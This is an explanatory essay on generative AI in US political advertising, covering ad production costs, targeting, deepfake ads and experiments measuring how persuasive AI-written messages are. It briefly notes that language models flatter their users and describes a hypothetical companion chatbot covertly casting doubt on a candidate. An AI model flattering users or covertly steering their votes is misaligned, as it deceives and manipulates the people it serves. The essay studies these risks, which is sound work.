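# Generative AI in political advertising: persuasion, voter manipulation and the limits of platform policy

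## How political advertising works and what generative AI changes

Political advertising is the paid distribution of messages meant to influence an election, a ballot measure or a public policy. The sponsor (whoever pays) may be a candidate, a party or an outside group. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Since about 2023, sponsors and their consultants have used it to write, illustrate and voice ads, and more recently to answer voters who write back.

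Early cases made news because they were rare. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee released an AI-made video of an imagined future under a re-elected Joe Biden, and in January 2024 a robocall imitated Biden's voice to voters in New Hampshire. By the 2026 US midterms the practice was ordinary. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) lists examples from both parties. The term "AI-generated ad" covers both a fully synthetic Georgia spot and a Maryland ad with one brief AI shot.

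Nearly everything known about how these ads are made comes from the United States, where spending is unusually high. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that AdImpact, a firm that tracks ad purchases, counted more than $12 billion in ad spending for the 2025–26 elections, the first midterm cycle to outspend a presidential one. Spending on AI-generated ads was about $187 million, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The United Kingdom bans paid political ads on television and radio, so the American economics of airtime do not apply there.

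### Paid ads, unpaid posts and the places they run

A candidate ad promotes or attacks someone running for office, while an issue ad argues for or against a policy or ballot measure. The categories can overlap. An ad about a senator's vote on a tax bill, shown a month before the election, is both.

A political ad is a message that someone pays to have shown, which distinguishes it from a post that an account publishes without buying distribution. Platforms keep public, searchable archives of the political ads they have carried, called ad libraries, but these do not include unpaid posts. Most ad rules do not cover unpaid posts either.

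Paying to produce a video does not make it a political ad unless someone also pays for people to see it, but people ignore this distinction in everyday speech. In 2026 a Batman-style AI video cast Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as the hero and the incumbent, Karen Bass, as the Joker. Newspapers and politicians called it an ad. CBS News reported that the filmmaker Charles Curran made it outside the campaign and did not disclose who financed it. Pratt then shared it on his own accounts. His campaign maintained that it had not commissioned the video, according to TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake*.

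How precisely a sponsor can target an ad depends on where it runs. A broadcast station sends the same ad to everyone watching in its area. Streaming services on internet-connected televisions can send different ads to different households, and social media platforms can target individuals. Broadcast and cable together still accounted for about 61% of US political ad spending through 28 October 2026, down from nearly 72% in the 2022 cycle, and streaming overtook cable for second place, according to TheWrap figures quoted in Political Wire's *Political Ad Spending Neared $12 Billion for Midterms* (2026).

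### Writing and making the spot

One South Carolina ad illustrates the first stages. In autumn 2025, a super PAC (an outside group that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate) wanted to help Alan Wilson, the state attorney general, win the Republican primary for governor. FP1 Strategies made the group a 30-second digital ad called "Name That Nancy", a game show whose contestants guess whether a quotation came from Nancy Mace, a Republican congresswoman, or Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic House speaker. FP1 generated the studio, audience and contestants with AI. Trent Wisecup, a partner at the firm, told Campaigns & Elections (*"A Parody Tool"*) that the job took a day and required no actors, set or week of shooting.

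Wisecup also says that drafting with AI takes him longer, contrary to the usual account. In *AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026), he describes putting each script for a big campaign through Google's Gemini, which he has primed with 125 of his award-winning ads, and revising until the model gives it an A. Because such models flatter their users, he then has Anthropic's Claude grade the same script. He used to need about five minutes to write a script that a client would approve, and the new routine has added hours to his week. Other consultants told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that they use AI for more ordinary tasks such as brainstorming, writing first drafts and summarizing policy memos.

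Generative AI makes sound and translation cheaper, as well as pictures. Some firms now use an AI voiceover in the rough cut they show a client. In *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, Glueck learns from a colleague at the *New York Times* about an ad that Jesse Jackson Jr. released while running for Congress in Illinois. In the ad, the former congressman Bobby Rush, whose vocal cords had been weakened by cancer, endorses Jackson in an AI-enhanced voice. A campaign that once paid for an English ad and hoped to afford a Spanish one later can now order both at once.

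The larger change may be in the number of versions. Melanie McGhee, an ad producer, recalled in AAPC's *From Hard Drives to Hyper-Personalization* that in 2016 the work was all about broadcast, whereas campaigns now also want six-second clips to run before online videos and vertical cuts for phones. Software is well suited to this repetitive work. A tool from the progressive start-up BattlegroundAI takes a headline, a sponsor's name and a few design choices and returns six display ads, according to Campaigns & Elections' *The Startup Betting on an AI Advertising Tool For Politics*. For television, David Naffis, chief executive of the ad platform Adwave, argued in Campaigns & Elections' *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* (2026) that a campaign which used to build two or three main spots per cycle can now generate dozens, and can respond to breaking news while it is still current.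 Naffis sells this service, so his warning is more notable than his pitch. He cautioned that making fifty versions of a muddled message does not make it clearer, and that in commercial advertising the clarity of the message explained most of the difference between variants.

### What production costs

Phil Vangelakos of the Republican firm Push Digital Group told Campaigns & Elections, apparently in 2025, that one employee can now use AI to finish in a few hours a production for which a traditional television producer would charge $20,000 or $30,000 (*How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns*). In May 2026 David Martin, Adwave's other co-founder, told The Washington Times (2026) that costs had fallen from between $10,000 and $15,000 to as little as $50. His earlier figure includes an agency and media buyers as well as a studio, so he is comparing a whole service with a piece of software.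 Naffis, also of Adwave, puts entry-level production in the hundreds of dollars.

Low cost figures for AI-made ads can leave out the filmmaker's fee, time and skill. Kalshi, a prediction-market company, ran an AI-made television commercial in June 2025. Its spokesman told Michigan Public (*An AI video ad is making a splash*, 2025) that the prompting cost under $2,000, but he would not disclose the filmmaker's fee. The filmmaker said he had needed 300 to 400 generations over two days to get 15 usable clips, and that a low price did not mean anyone could do it.

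Nobody in this group has published prices for the same ad made with and without AI, and most of them sell or buy AI-made advertising. AI clearly makes ads cheaper to produce, but the size of the saving depends on what the old price covered and whether the new one includes paying a skilled person to use the tools.

The saving matters more in small races. Naffis gives the example of a state assembly candidate with $200,000 for the entire campaign. At Vangelakos's old prices, two spots would cost that candidate $40,000 to $60,000, or 20% to 30% of the budget, before any voter had seen them. In a Senate race with a media budget of $10 million, the same two spots would take up at most 0.6%. Cheap production therefore changes who can afford a professional-looking ad far more than it changes what rich campaigns can do. Vangelakos says his firm now accepts state house races it would once have turned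 away.

### Finding an audience and paying to reach it

Before buying ads, a campaign sorts voters into groups. *The Ultimate Guide to Political Advertising in 2026*, by the ad technology seller Basis, divides them into those who need persuasion, those who need activation and those already lost. Activation, which political scientists call mobilisation, means getting people who already agree with the campaign to vote, sign or donate. Vendors also use narrower segments. In 2024 Digiday described segments such as "Safety-Net Seniors" and "Money-Minded Undecideds". The second group consists of retired baby boomers on less than $25,000 a year who care about saving money and affordable medicines.

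Microtargeting is the use of data about a person to choose which message they see, and it is older than generative AI. Campaigns sort people into segments using voter lists, consumer data and conventional statistics. Generative AI can produce a separate message for every segment, which used to be too expensive.

The sponsor then has to pay to have the ad shown. On television, sponsors buy slots from stations. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, US law bars stations from charging candidates more than the station's lowest rate for comparable time, while outside groups pay market rates. On social media, the platform runs an auction each time a person opens a feed. It combines each advertiser's preset bid with a prediction of how the person will respond, then shows the winning ad.

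Making an ad cheaply does not reduce the cost of delivering it to voters. A group called Citizens for Sanity paid six figures for a 2026 campaign featuring a 15-second AI song parody about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). In June, while production prices were collapsing, AdImpact raised its spending forecasts from $5.2 billion to $5.6 billion for broadcast and from $2.4 billion to $2.7 billion for connected television, according to MediaPost's *Biggest Midterm Cycle To Date, Political Ad Spend Reaches $4B Through June* (2026). If more candidates can afford to make an ad, more of them will bid for the same evening slots in October, which if anything pushes prices up.

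Generative AI can make a commercial for very little money, but platforms still charge each time they show it. Enthusiasts tend to conflate these two costs. Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026) quotes a prediction that AI will make a commercial for almost nothing, design its placement on social media, track the response and adjust, all for "not even pennies on the dollar". Better placement might also stretch a budget, because an ad that people respond to can win an auction with a lower bid. Unpaid posts avoid the platform's charge, so production is most of their cost, and a video like Curran's can reach many people without anyone paying for ad space.

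Most political ads are fixed texts, images or videos that the viewer cannot reply to. The company Convos instead builds a chatbot from a candidate's website, record and past remarks, and texts voters an invitation to talk to it. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reported that Convos messaged more than a million voters for a Democratic-aligned group in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race and had over 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or roughly one per hundred people texted. The group's candidate won by a large margin, but the result alone cannot establish whether the chatbot helped.

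### Testing variants and measuring the response

Political advertisers now test some ads on AI-simulated voters before real voters see them. Wisecup tries his scripts on an AI playing two archetypal voters, a man and a woman with invented biographies, and he thinks the results rival the best focus groups he has attended. Republican campaigns use a service called Aaru, which simulates the voters of a given area and predicts their reactions to ads, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Users praise its speed and price, but this is not evidence that the simulated voters respond to ads as real voters do.

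Once an ad is running, the sponsor can count clicks, donations and website visits, and shift money to the version that does best. Naffis concedes that this feedback is slow and noisy on streaming television. A more serious problem is that the people who see an ad differ from those who don't. Campaigns target likely supporters, and the platform's software shows each version to the people most likely to respond, so a high response may reflect only who saw the ad.

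A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 voters and randomly assigns half to watch the ad and half to watch an unrelated video. Because the assignment ignores age, party and everything else about the voters, the two groups start out alike apart from chance differences, even in traits nobody measured. Afterwards everyone answers the same question. If 52% of the ad group and 50% of the other group intend to vote for the sponsor, the persuasive effect is the difference, 2 percentage points. Many studies instead ask for a rating from 0 to 100 and compare the averages. A 2-point difference on that scale is a different quantity, because many people can rate the sponsor slightly higher without any of them changing their vote.

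That 2-point difference could still be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, its margin of error is about 4.4 points either way, so the ad might have had no effect or even lost votes. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes around 19,000 people per group. Effects of about this size can decide close elections, but small studies can't measure them reliably.

The choice of control group also determines what an experiment measures. Comparing an AI-written ad with no ad measures the ad's effect, while comparing it with a human-written ad measures what the AI added. People often quote the first kind of result as though it were the second. Outside surveys, many people assigned to receive an ad never notice it. If only half notice it and the whole group moves by an average of 1 point, those who noticed it moved by about 2, assuming the ad had no effect on the rest. American researchers can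 check public records to see whether someone voted, but because the ballot is secret, they depend on surveys or precinct totals to study vote choice.

### Assistance, satire and deception

More than half of campaign consultants say they use AI regularly, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Most AI use in campaigns is invisible to viewers, who have no way of telling that a model tidied a script or filled in a background. Such routine assistance raises few questions that speechwriters and photo editors did not already raise.

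Openly artificial satire works only if the audience can tell it is artificial. When Andrew Cuomo ran for mayor of New York in 2025, his campaign used AI to show him driving a subway train and washing windows. His spokesman told NOTUS that the campaign wanted a cartoonish look to stand out in a crowded market. The Texas Tribune (2026) reviewed five months of Facebook and YouTube ads from before the state's March primary and found ads depicting Talarico as a vampire named "Taxula" and Donald Trump as a baby.

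Deception leaves the viewer believing something false about the real world. It usually relies on deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic audio, images or video of a real person saying or doing something they did not. *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, describes a deepfake released by Georgia congressman Mike Collins in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say that he has only ever seen a farm on Instagram.

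Ads that mix true and false material are hard to judge. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Senate Republicans' campaign arm, released a video in which a lifelike AI-generated Talarico recited posts that the real one had written years earlier. The committee defended the video by saying the words were his own, but he had never recited them on camera. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that in October his opponent, Ken Paxton, put Talarico's real remarks into an invented scene of him rewriting Genesis, with a notice about AI only at the 20-second mark. Ads can also mislead without AI. PolitiFact traced the claim in the Citizens for Sanity ads that Talarico "loves trans children" to a 2023 interview in which he was speaking of children who had come to the State Capitol to advocate for themselves.

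A disclaimer, a notice in or beside an ad saying that AI helped to make it, does not sort these cases neatly. Reuters described the words "AI-generated" in small type in a corner of the committee's March ad, but KSL reported that the ad had no disclosure. Voters scrolling past will often miss a label if newsrooms examining the same video can disagree about whether it is there. Obvious parody can also mislead some viewers. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told the Tribune that many people take parody literally, and that its makers are too often happy when they do.

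Sometimes even the use of AI is in dispute. A February 2026 ad for Jasmine Crockett, Talarico's rival in the Democratic primary, ends with her surrounded by a huge crowd. Gemini identified the image as made with Google's AI, and the Tribune's reporters noticed blurred faces around the edges, but they could not be certain it was AI-generated. Crockett's campaign said the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" but did not say whether the crowd was real.

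## Arguments for and against treating political advertising as a separate risk

Fraudsters, shops and foreign propagandists also use generative AI to influence people, so political ads are a separate risk only if something sets them apart. People who think something does usually rely on a mix of five claims. A sponsor can pay for an audience. It can tell different people different things without its opponents noticing. An election has a fixed date, after which a correction is too late to affect the vote. Very few votes can decide a close race. Finally, the sponsor is usually a lawful, named organisation whose speech the law protects, so nobody can simply shut it down the way they could a fraudster.

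All five claims could be true even if the total harm were small. Sceptics mostly argue that AI-made ads change few votes, but someone could accept that and still think such ads need their own rules.

### Payment and exposure

Burtell and Woodside (2023) made an early case for concern in *Artificial Influence*, warning that if campaigns could buy persuasion from a commercial AI provider, money "might be the only thing needed to persuade large audiences."

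Reaching a large audience is the hard part. Political scientists often split persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments guarantee that people receive the message by paying them to read or watch it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) complained that almost all research on AI persuasion therefore ignores the cost of reaching people.

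*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that a message's total impact is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on each of them, and that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness. The most widely seen posts and videos can have audiences tens or hundreds of times larger than usual, while even the most persuasive messages seldom beat the average by anything like that factor. For example, if a video reaches 10,000 people and changes the minds of one in a thousand, it persuades ten people. Tripling its persuasiveness would raise the total to 30, while showing the original video to a million people would raise it to 1,000.

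Tappin's argument gives reasons both for and against treating paid political ads as a separate risk. Most AI-made content never finds an audience, but sponsors pay for ads to reach one, so persuasive AI is more worrying in ads than in posts from an obscure account. However, the size of that audience depends on the sponsor's budget, and generative AI does not make airtime cheaper. A rich sponsor with a dull, human-made ad will usually outdo a poor one with a brilliant AI-made ad. The argument therefore implies that campaign money is a more pressing concern than campaigns' use of AI.

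The case for concern is stronger, however, when a sponsor's budget is fixed. Tappin compares all kinds of digital content, whose audiences differ enormously, but a sponsor with $1 million to spend has more or less fixed its exposure and can only improve the ad. If AI helped it find a version 50% more persuasive, that would be worth as much as another $500,000 of airtime. Any campaign would want that gain, even though it is far smaller than a hundredfold difference.

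Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of gaining a supporter through a YouTube ad. In a survey experiment with American participants, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally persuasive on whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Five weeks later, each had raised support by roughly 5 percentage points. The researchers then asked 12 experts how much of such an effect would remain if people saw a YouTube ad they could not skip. They used the lowest answer, 1%, which gives an effect of 0.05 points, or one new supporter for every 2,000 showings. At $50 per thousand showings, the price practitioners gave them, each new supporter would cost $100.

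Researchers spent $199.74 on Meta ads to recruit people to talk to the chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the model. If one conversation in twenty wins a supporter, each supporter costs $74. Offering people $1 to chat lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a paid survey site, to $48.

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because the researchers discounted the video's effect by 99% but did not discount the chatbot's, a limitation they acknowledge. Their median expert thought 14% of the video's effect would remain. At that rate, winning a supporter by video costs about $7, far less than by chatbot. These supporters back a tuition policy and may not change their vote for any candidate.

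It is harder to dispute that, for now, ordinary ads reach far more people than chatbots do, even if chatbots are more persuasive. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. That is just under 1%, close to the rate Convos achieved with its texts to Wisconsin voters. YouTube estimated that a month of unskippable ads could reach 42 million people. Newer models may persuade better than the 2024 and 2025 ones in this study. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat even champion debaters. But the typical conversation in that study lasted 14 minutes, with paid participants, and the researchers list reach as a barrier.

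### Targeting, deadlines and close races

When a sponsor advertises on television, its opponent can see the ad and answer it. Online, the same sponsor can promise pensioners higher pensions and younger voters lower taxes without either group seeing the other's ad. This worry predates generative AI. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) warned that advertisers could use people's personality data to "covertly exploit weaknesses in their character". Advertisers lacked a cheap way to write a separate text for every group, and generative AI provides one.

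These ads are less hidden than people often suppose, because opponents can look them up in an ad library. Searching through hundreds of near-identical versions takes time, though, and a voter who receives one has no reason to look for the rest. Most political ad spending in the United States also still goes to broadcast and cable. Persuasion is easier to hide in private conversations, which no ad library would hold. Burtell and Woodside imagine a chatbot that acts as someone's romantic partner, asks what they thought of a debate, and then casts doubt on one candidate in terms chosen for that person.

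Campaigns also use less targeting than they could. Simon and Altay, in *Don't Panic Yet*, review research showing that campaigns around the world spend most of their targeting money on ads aimed by a single criterion, such as gender. In Europe, law, budgets and habit limit targeting. Official US campaigns in 2020 used their most precise Facebook targeting mainly for highly negative messages, which is not very reassuring, since attacks are the ads an opponent most needs to see. Simon and Altay also defend tailoring itself, pointing out that parties have always canvassed different groups about different concerns, and that AI could help them reach linguistic minorities and other people whom the mainstream media neglect. This seems right, but tailoring becomes a problem when promises are false or contradict one another, because it makes that easier to hide.

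The election deadline is a more distinctive feature. A voter cannot take back a ballot the way a buyer can often return a bad mattress, and the winner holds office for years. An attack ad that first runs on the final weekend leaves its target very little time to notice it, make a reply and buy airtime. Any reply will come too late for people who voted early.

Because persuasion tends to fade, late ads are even more tempting. In Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments, the average effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues note in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2025) that researchers and pundits generally expect the effects of partisan media to decay quickly too. If the effects of ads fade in the same way, a lie told in the spring will have lost most of its influence by a November election, while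 one told the weekend before will still have much of it.

All this assumes that a correction would have worked if it had come in time. Simon and Altay cite several studies in which fact-checks reliably made people's beliefs more accurate but had a negligible influence on their feelings about a candidate or their voting intentions. If that holds generally, two extra weeks for corrections would leave voters better informed but barely change the result. It may also mean that many of the original falsehoods changed few votes.

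A small effect matters more in a close race, so it is a mistake to dismiss small effects out of hand. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. At Chen and colleagues' price of $100 per supporter, that is less than $54,000 of advertising. But nobody knew in advance that the margin would be 537, and both parties spend heavily wherever they expect a close result. The political scientist Alexander Coppock also found that American political ads were not substantially more effective in battleground states than elsewhere (Political Wire, *Study Finds Political Ads Have Little Persuasive Power*, 2020). And the importance of small effects in close races is not evidence that AI makes those effects larger.

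### Commercial ads, scams and foreign operations

Most of these features also turn up in other kinds of influence. The last row below describes the United States.

| Feature | Political ad | Commercial ad | Scam | Covert foreign operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys exposure | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Tells different people different things | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correction can come too late | After voting | Less often | After the victim pays | If aimed at an election |
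| Small shifts can decide an outcome for everyone | In close races | Rarely | No | If aimed at an election |
| Lawful, named sponsor | Usually | Usually | No | No |
| Strong legal protection for the message | Yes | Partial | No | Little |

Political advertising most closely resembles commercial advertising, in which a company also buys audiences, targets them and puts its name on the ad. But if an ad wins a soap maker 1% more customers, it sells 1% more soap, whereas a candidate who gains 1% more votes may win the whole office and then govern everyone, including people who never saw the ad.

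Scams harm their victims one at a time, and hardly anyone defends them, so a platform can delete them without taking a political side. Covert foreign operations can have the same targets as campaign ads and exploit the same election deadline. Burtell and Woodside mention Russia's Internet Research Agency and the people the Chinese government is thought to enlist to make itself look more popular online. These operations depend on hiding who is behind them. Once investigators expose the source, a platform can remove the accounts regardless of what they posted. Exposing the source of a campaign ad achieves much less, because the sponsor is usually named on it already.

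The strongest argument for treating political advertising as a separate risk is that an election result binds everyone and the advertiser has every right to take part in the election. A platform that removes a candidate's ad as misleading is intervening in the election, and an official who does so may be intervening in an election for their own job. Taking down a fake investment scheme doesn't raise this problem.

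A named sponsor is also easier to hold to account, because opponents can sue it, embarrass it or beat it at the next election. Simon and Altay make a similar argument about trusted news sources, which they expect to avoid misleading people with AI because getting caught would ruin them. This kind of accountability should restrain a candidate who hopes for a long career, but it will do less to restrain an outside group that few voters have heard of and that may not exist in two years.

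### Objections about influence

Simon and Altay's main objection is that a lack of supply never limited the influence of misleading material. The internet already holds far more of it than anyone looks at, and the people who consume a lot tend to go looking for it, so making more changes little unless there is unmet demand. This argument is good for unpaid posts but weaker for ads, which reach people who did not ask for them. However, paying to show people an ad does not guarantee their attention. Simon and Altay cite campaigners who say people often ignore personalised political ads, and evidence that the more persuasive ads people meet, the more sceptical they become and the less they remember. If every campaign makes fifty versions of an ad, each will probably get less attention.

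They also point out that deception was easy before generative AI. Photoshop could alter a picture, and a false caption on a real one was often enough for people who already liked the story. In their view, the source matters more than production quality, so a low-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a high-quality one from a stranger. That reasoning applies poorly to deepfakes of an opponent speaking, which Photoshop could not produce. If a senator appears to confess to something, the senator is the apparent source, and viewers may not much care that a rival paid to show it.

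Another objection is that partisans are hard to persuade. Party loyalty often forms early in life and affects how people interpret other information. Simon and Altay describe a study in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. Coppock's results complicate this, because Republicans, Democrats and independents all moved a little in response to ads, and in similar ways. The objection is also weaker in a party primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party, or when the aim is mobilisation, for which loyal partisans are the ideal audience. Most of this evidence is American. Voters in a country with six parties may switch more readily because they can move to a party similar to their own.

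The common claim that rival campaigns cancel each other out holds only if they are evenly matched. Suppose one side's ads reach two million people and the other's reach one million, and each side wins one supporter per 2,000 people reached. The bigger campaign gains 1,000 supporters and the smaller one 500, a net advantage of 500. If both sides then use an AI tool that doubles the effect of their ads, the gains become 2,000 and 1,000, and the net advantage doubles to 1,000. Equal access to better persuasion can therefore widen a lead gained by spending more, at least until the bigger campaign runs out of people it can persuade. To cancel out the other's ads, each side must also know what it is answering, which hidden targeting prevents.

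Even when campaigns are evenly matched, power could shift to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this could happen if both sides depend on those systems, because the companies can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

The most hopeful objection is that AI may help challengers with little money. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI will transform public opinion, but expect some of its largest political effects among "lower-capacity actors", who could not previously afford to produce or monitor much. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise think that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. The benefit is limited because challengers must still pay to reach an audience. Even so, strict rules on AI ads might hold back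 a first-time candidate for a state assembly, while barely affecting a campaign that can afford a film crew.

Some harms don't require anyone to change their vote. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worries more about trust than persuasion. If people come to believe that politicians are using AI to meddle in elections, they may stop regarding the results as fair, even if the meddling barely works. The objections about small effects don't address this loss of trust.

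### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Critics who call AI-made political ads manipulative use the word for anything from a tailored email to a forged confession. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that treating persuasion in general as manipulation denies the legitimacy of campaigning and denigrates the voters whom campaigns persuade. A useful definition of manipulation has to leave campaigns some honest way to change people's minds.

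Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which typically works by threats. They disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes one influential view, that manipulation is influence the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits secret targeting well. But guilt trips and nagging also seem manipulative, even though they are obvious to their targets.

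The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed a different test in 1980, under which influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against what the person would otherwise have chosen. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, objects that this leaves out the "Daisy" ad from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 campaign. The ad shows a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice insinuates that Barry Goldwater is likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a classic example of manipulation, but it appeals to fear openly, and Noggle finds it hard to say where the deception lies.

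Noggle's own 1996 theory treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. As Klenk summarises it in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a manipulator tries to lead someone into what the manipulator considers a mistake in belief, desire or emotion. On this account, Johnson's campaign manipulated viewers if it wanted them to fear Goldwater more than it thought he deserved, but was persuading them if it sincerely believed he was that dangerous.

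Klenk calls the trickery account the most influential and then argues against it. One difficulty is that outsiders rarely know what a sponsor believes. AI adds another, because if software writes fifty versions of an ad and the platform favours whichever gets the most clicks, perhaps nobody at the campaign considered whether the winning version misleads people. The account is still a good working definition, because it separates the wrong from the tool used to commit it. Three ads against an invented state senator, who once voted against a bill to fund a rural hospital, show how it applies.

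Suppose a sponsor uses AI to write an accurate ad about a senator's vote against a hospital funding bill, and shows it only to people over 65 who live near the hospital. If the sponsor thinks the vote gives those people a good reason to oppose her, the ad is persuasion, however precise the targeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that choosing which accurate facts to present may also be manipulative. If the senator voted no because a rival bill gave the hospital more money, and the sponsor leaves that out so that viewers will think she wants the hospital closed, the ad is a trick even though every word is true.

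Next, suppose the sponsor finds a genuine recording in which she says, "My opponents claim that I want to close this hospital", and cuts the first four words. Every remaining frame is real, and no AI is involved. The ad is manipulative because the sponsor knows that viewers will believe something false, but a rule against synthetic media would not cover it. The Citizens for Sanity ads about Talarico and "trans children" also relied on real words taken out of context.

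Finally, suppose the sponsor makes a deepfake in which the senator announces that she will close the hospital. This is hidden, deceptive and a trick, so it fails every test above. Morally it is very close to the trimmed recording. The practical difference is that journalists can correct the trimmed recording by finding the full version and playing the missing words, but a deepfake has no fuller version, so the senator has to persuade people that she never said something they have just watched her say.

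Fabrication doesn't always involve manipulation, however. Whoever turned Talarico into a vampire presumably did not expect Texans to believe it. The Senate Republicans' video of him reciting his own old posts is harder to judge. The answer depends on whether the committee wanted viewers to believe only that he had written those words, which was true, or also that he had read them to a camera.

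## Experiments with AI-written messages and tailored ads

In most experiments on AI-written political messages, researchers recruit a few thousand people online, show each of them a short text arguing for a position, and ask how far they agree with it. A control group answers the same questions after reading something irrelevant, or nothing. The texts are static, so readers cannot reply to them. At around 200 words, they resemble a campaign email or a long Facebook post more than a 30-second television spot.

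### AI writers and human writers

An early large test used foreign propaganda rather than campaign ads. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, write new articles on the same topics. Each prompt contained a sentence or two from the original, plus three unrelated propaganda pieces to imitate. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, for instance that sanctions on Iran and Russia had helped the United States control businesses and governments in Europe. Among people who had read nothing on the topic, 24.4% agreed, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

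A gain of 19 percentage points in the share who agree is very large for political persuasion, and the choice of claims probably explains much of it. Few Americans have a settled opinion about how sanctions affect European businesses, so an article on the subject can easily sway readers. Some readers may also have simply repeated what they had just read.

A little human help made GPT-3's articles about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of the 18 articles did not make the intended point, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, no longer significantly below the original. A tidier prompt produced 46.4%. The paper's most quotable figure, 52.7%, comes from combining the tidier prompt with the best-performing of three articles on each topic. It deserves some suspicion because the researchers picked those articles using the same survey answers they then reported, so luck as well as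 quality could affect the choice. The original propaganda had only one article per topic, so it could not benefit from the same selection. It was also a modest benchmark, with typos and grammatical errors, and only 38.7% of its readers found it trustworthy.

For real propagandists, the main attraction of AI may be the volume of content it lets them produce. *Generative propaganda* examined a state-backed disinformation site before and after it adopted AI, and found that the tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of topics.

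Opinions about familiar policies move much less. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans, run in late 2022 using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The researchers measured support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after people read a message. The control group read about topics such as the history of skiing. Compared with that group, AI-written messages raised support by 3.62 points for a smoking ban in public places and by 1.81 points for a ban on assault weapons. The average increase across four other policies, including a carbon tax and automatic voter registration, was 3.15 points.

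Messages by ordinary people did about as well, at 3.36 points on smoking and 2.35 on guns. For the smoking messages, the researchers recruited writers online and promised $100 to whoever was most persuasive. The AI therefore matched motivated amateurs, which is easier than matching a political consultant. Having people choose the most promising of five AI messages added 0.94 points across the two experiments, just short of statistical significance.

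In the gun experiment, 94.4% of people who read an AI message thought a human had written it. Across the smoking and gun experiments, readers rated the AI messages' authors as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human writers, but less inclined to tell stories. Both kinds of message worked better on Democrats than on Republicans, but neither ban is a conservative cause, so this may reflect the policies more than the voters. The AI messages also shifted people's views more if they already leaned towards the policy, which makes them more useful for rallying a campaign's own side than for winning over the other.

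### Larger and newer models

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) tested whether larger models write more persuasive political messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues, such as border restrictions and work requirements for Medicaid. The models ranged from one with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size) to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then the leading commercial systems. In April and May 2024, 25,982 US adults gave their opinion on one of the issues after reading an AI message, a human one or nothing. A message from a model of average size shifted their opinions by 5.77 percentage points on the attitude scale.

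Bigger models were more persuasive, but each further gain required a larger increase in size. In the main analysis, doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points whatever its starting size, so going from 7 to 14 billion parameters adds as much as going from 70 to 140 billion. A curve that levels off fitted the data slightly better. On that curve, a model ten times the assumed size of the largest ones would gain less than one point, and a model a hundred times that size would gain 1.25. These extrapolations are uncertain because another curve, which fitted only a little worse, puts the possible gain at up to 5 points, and because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the commercial models, which their developers do not publish.

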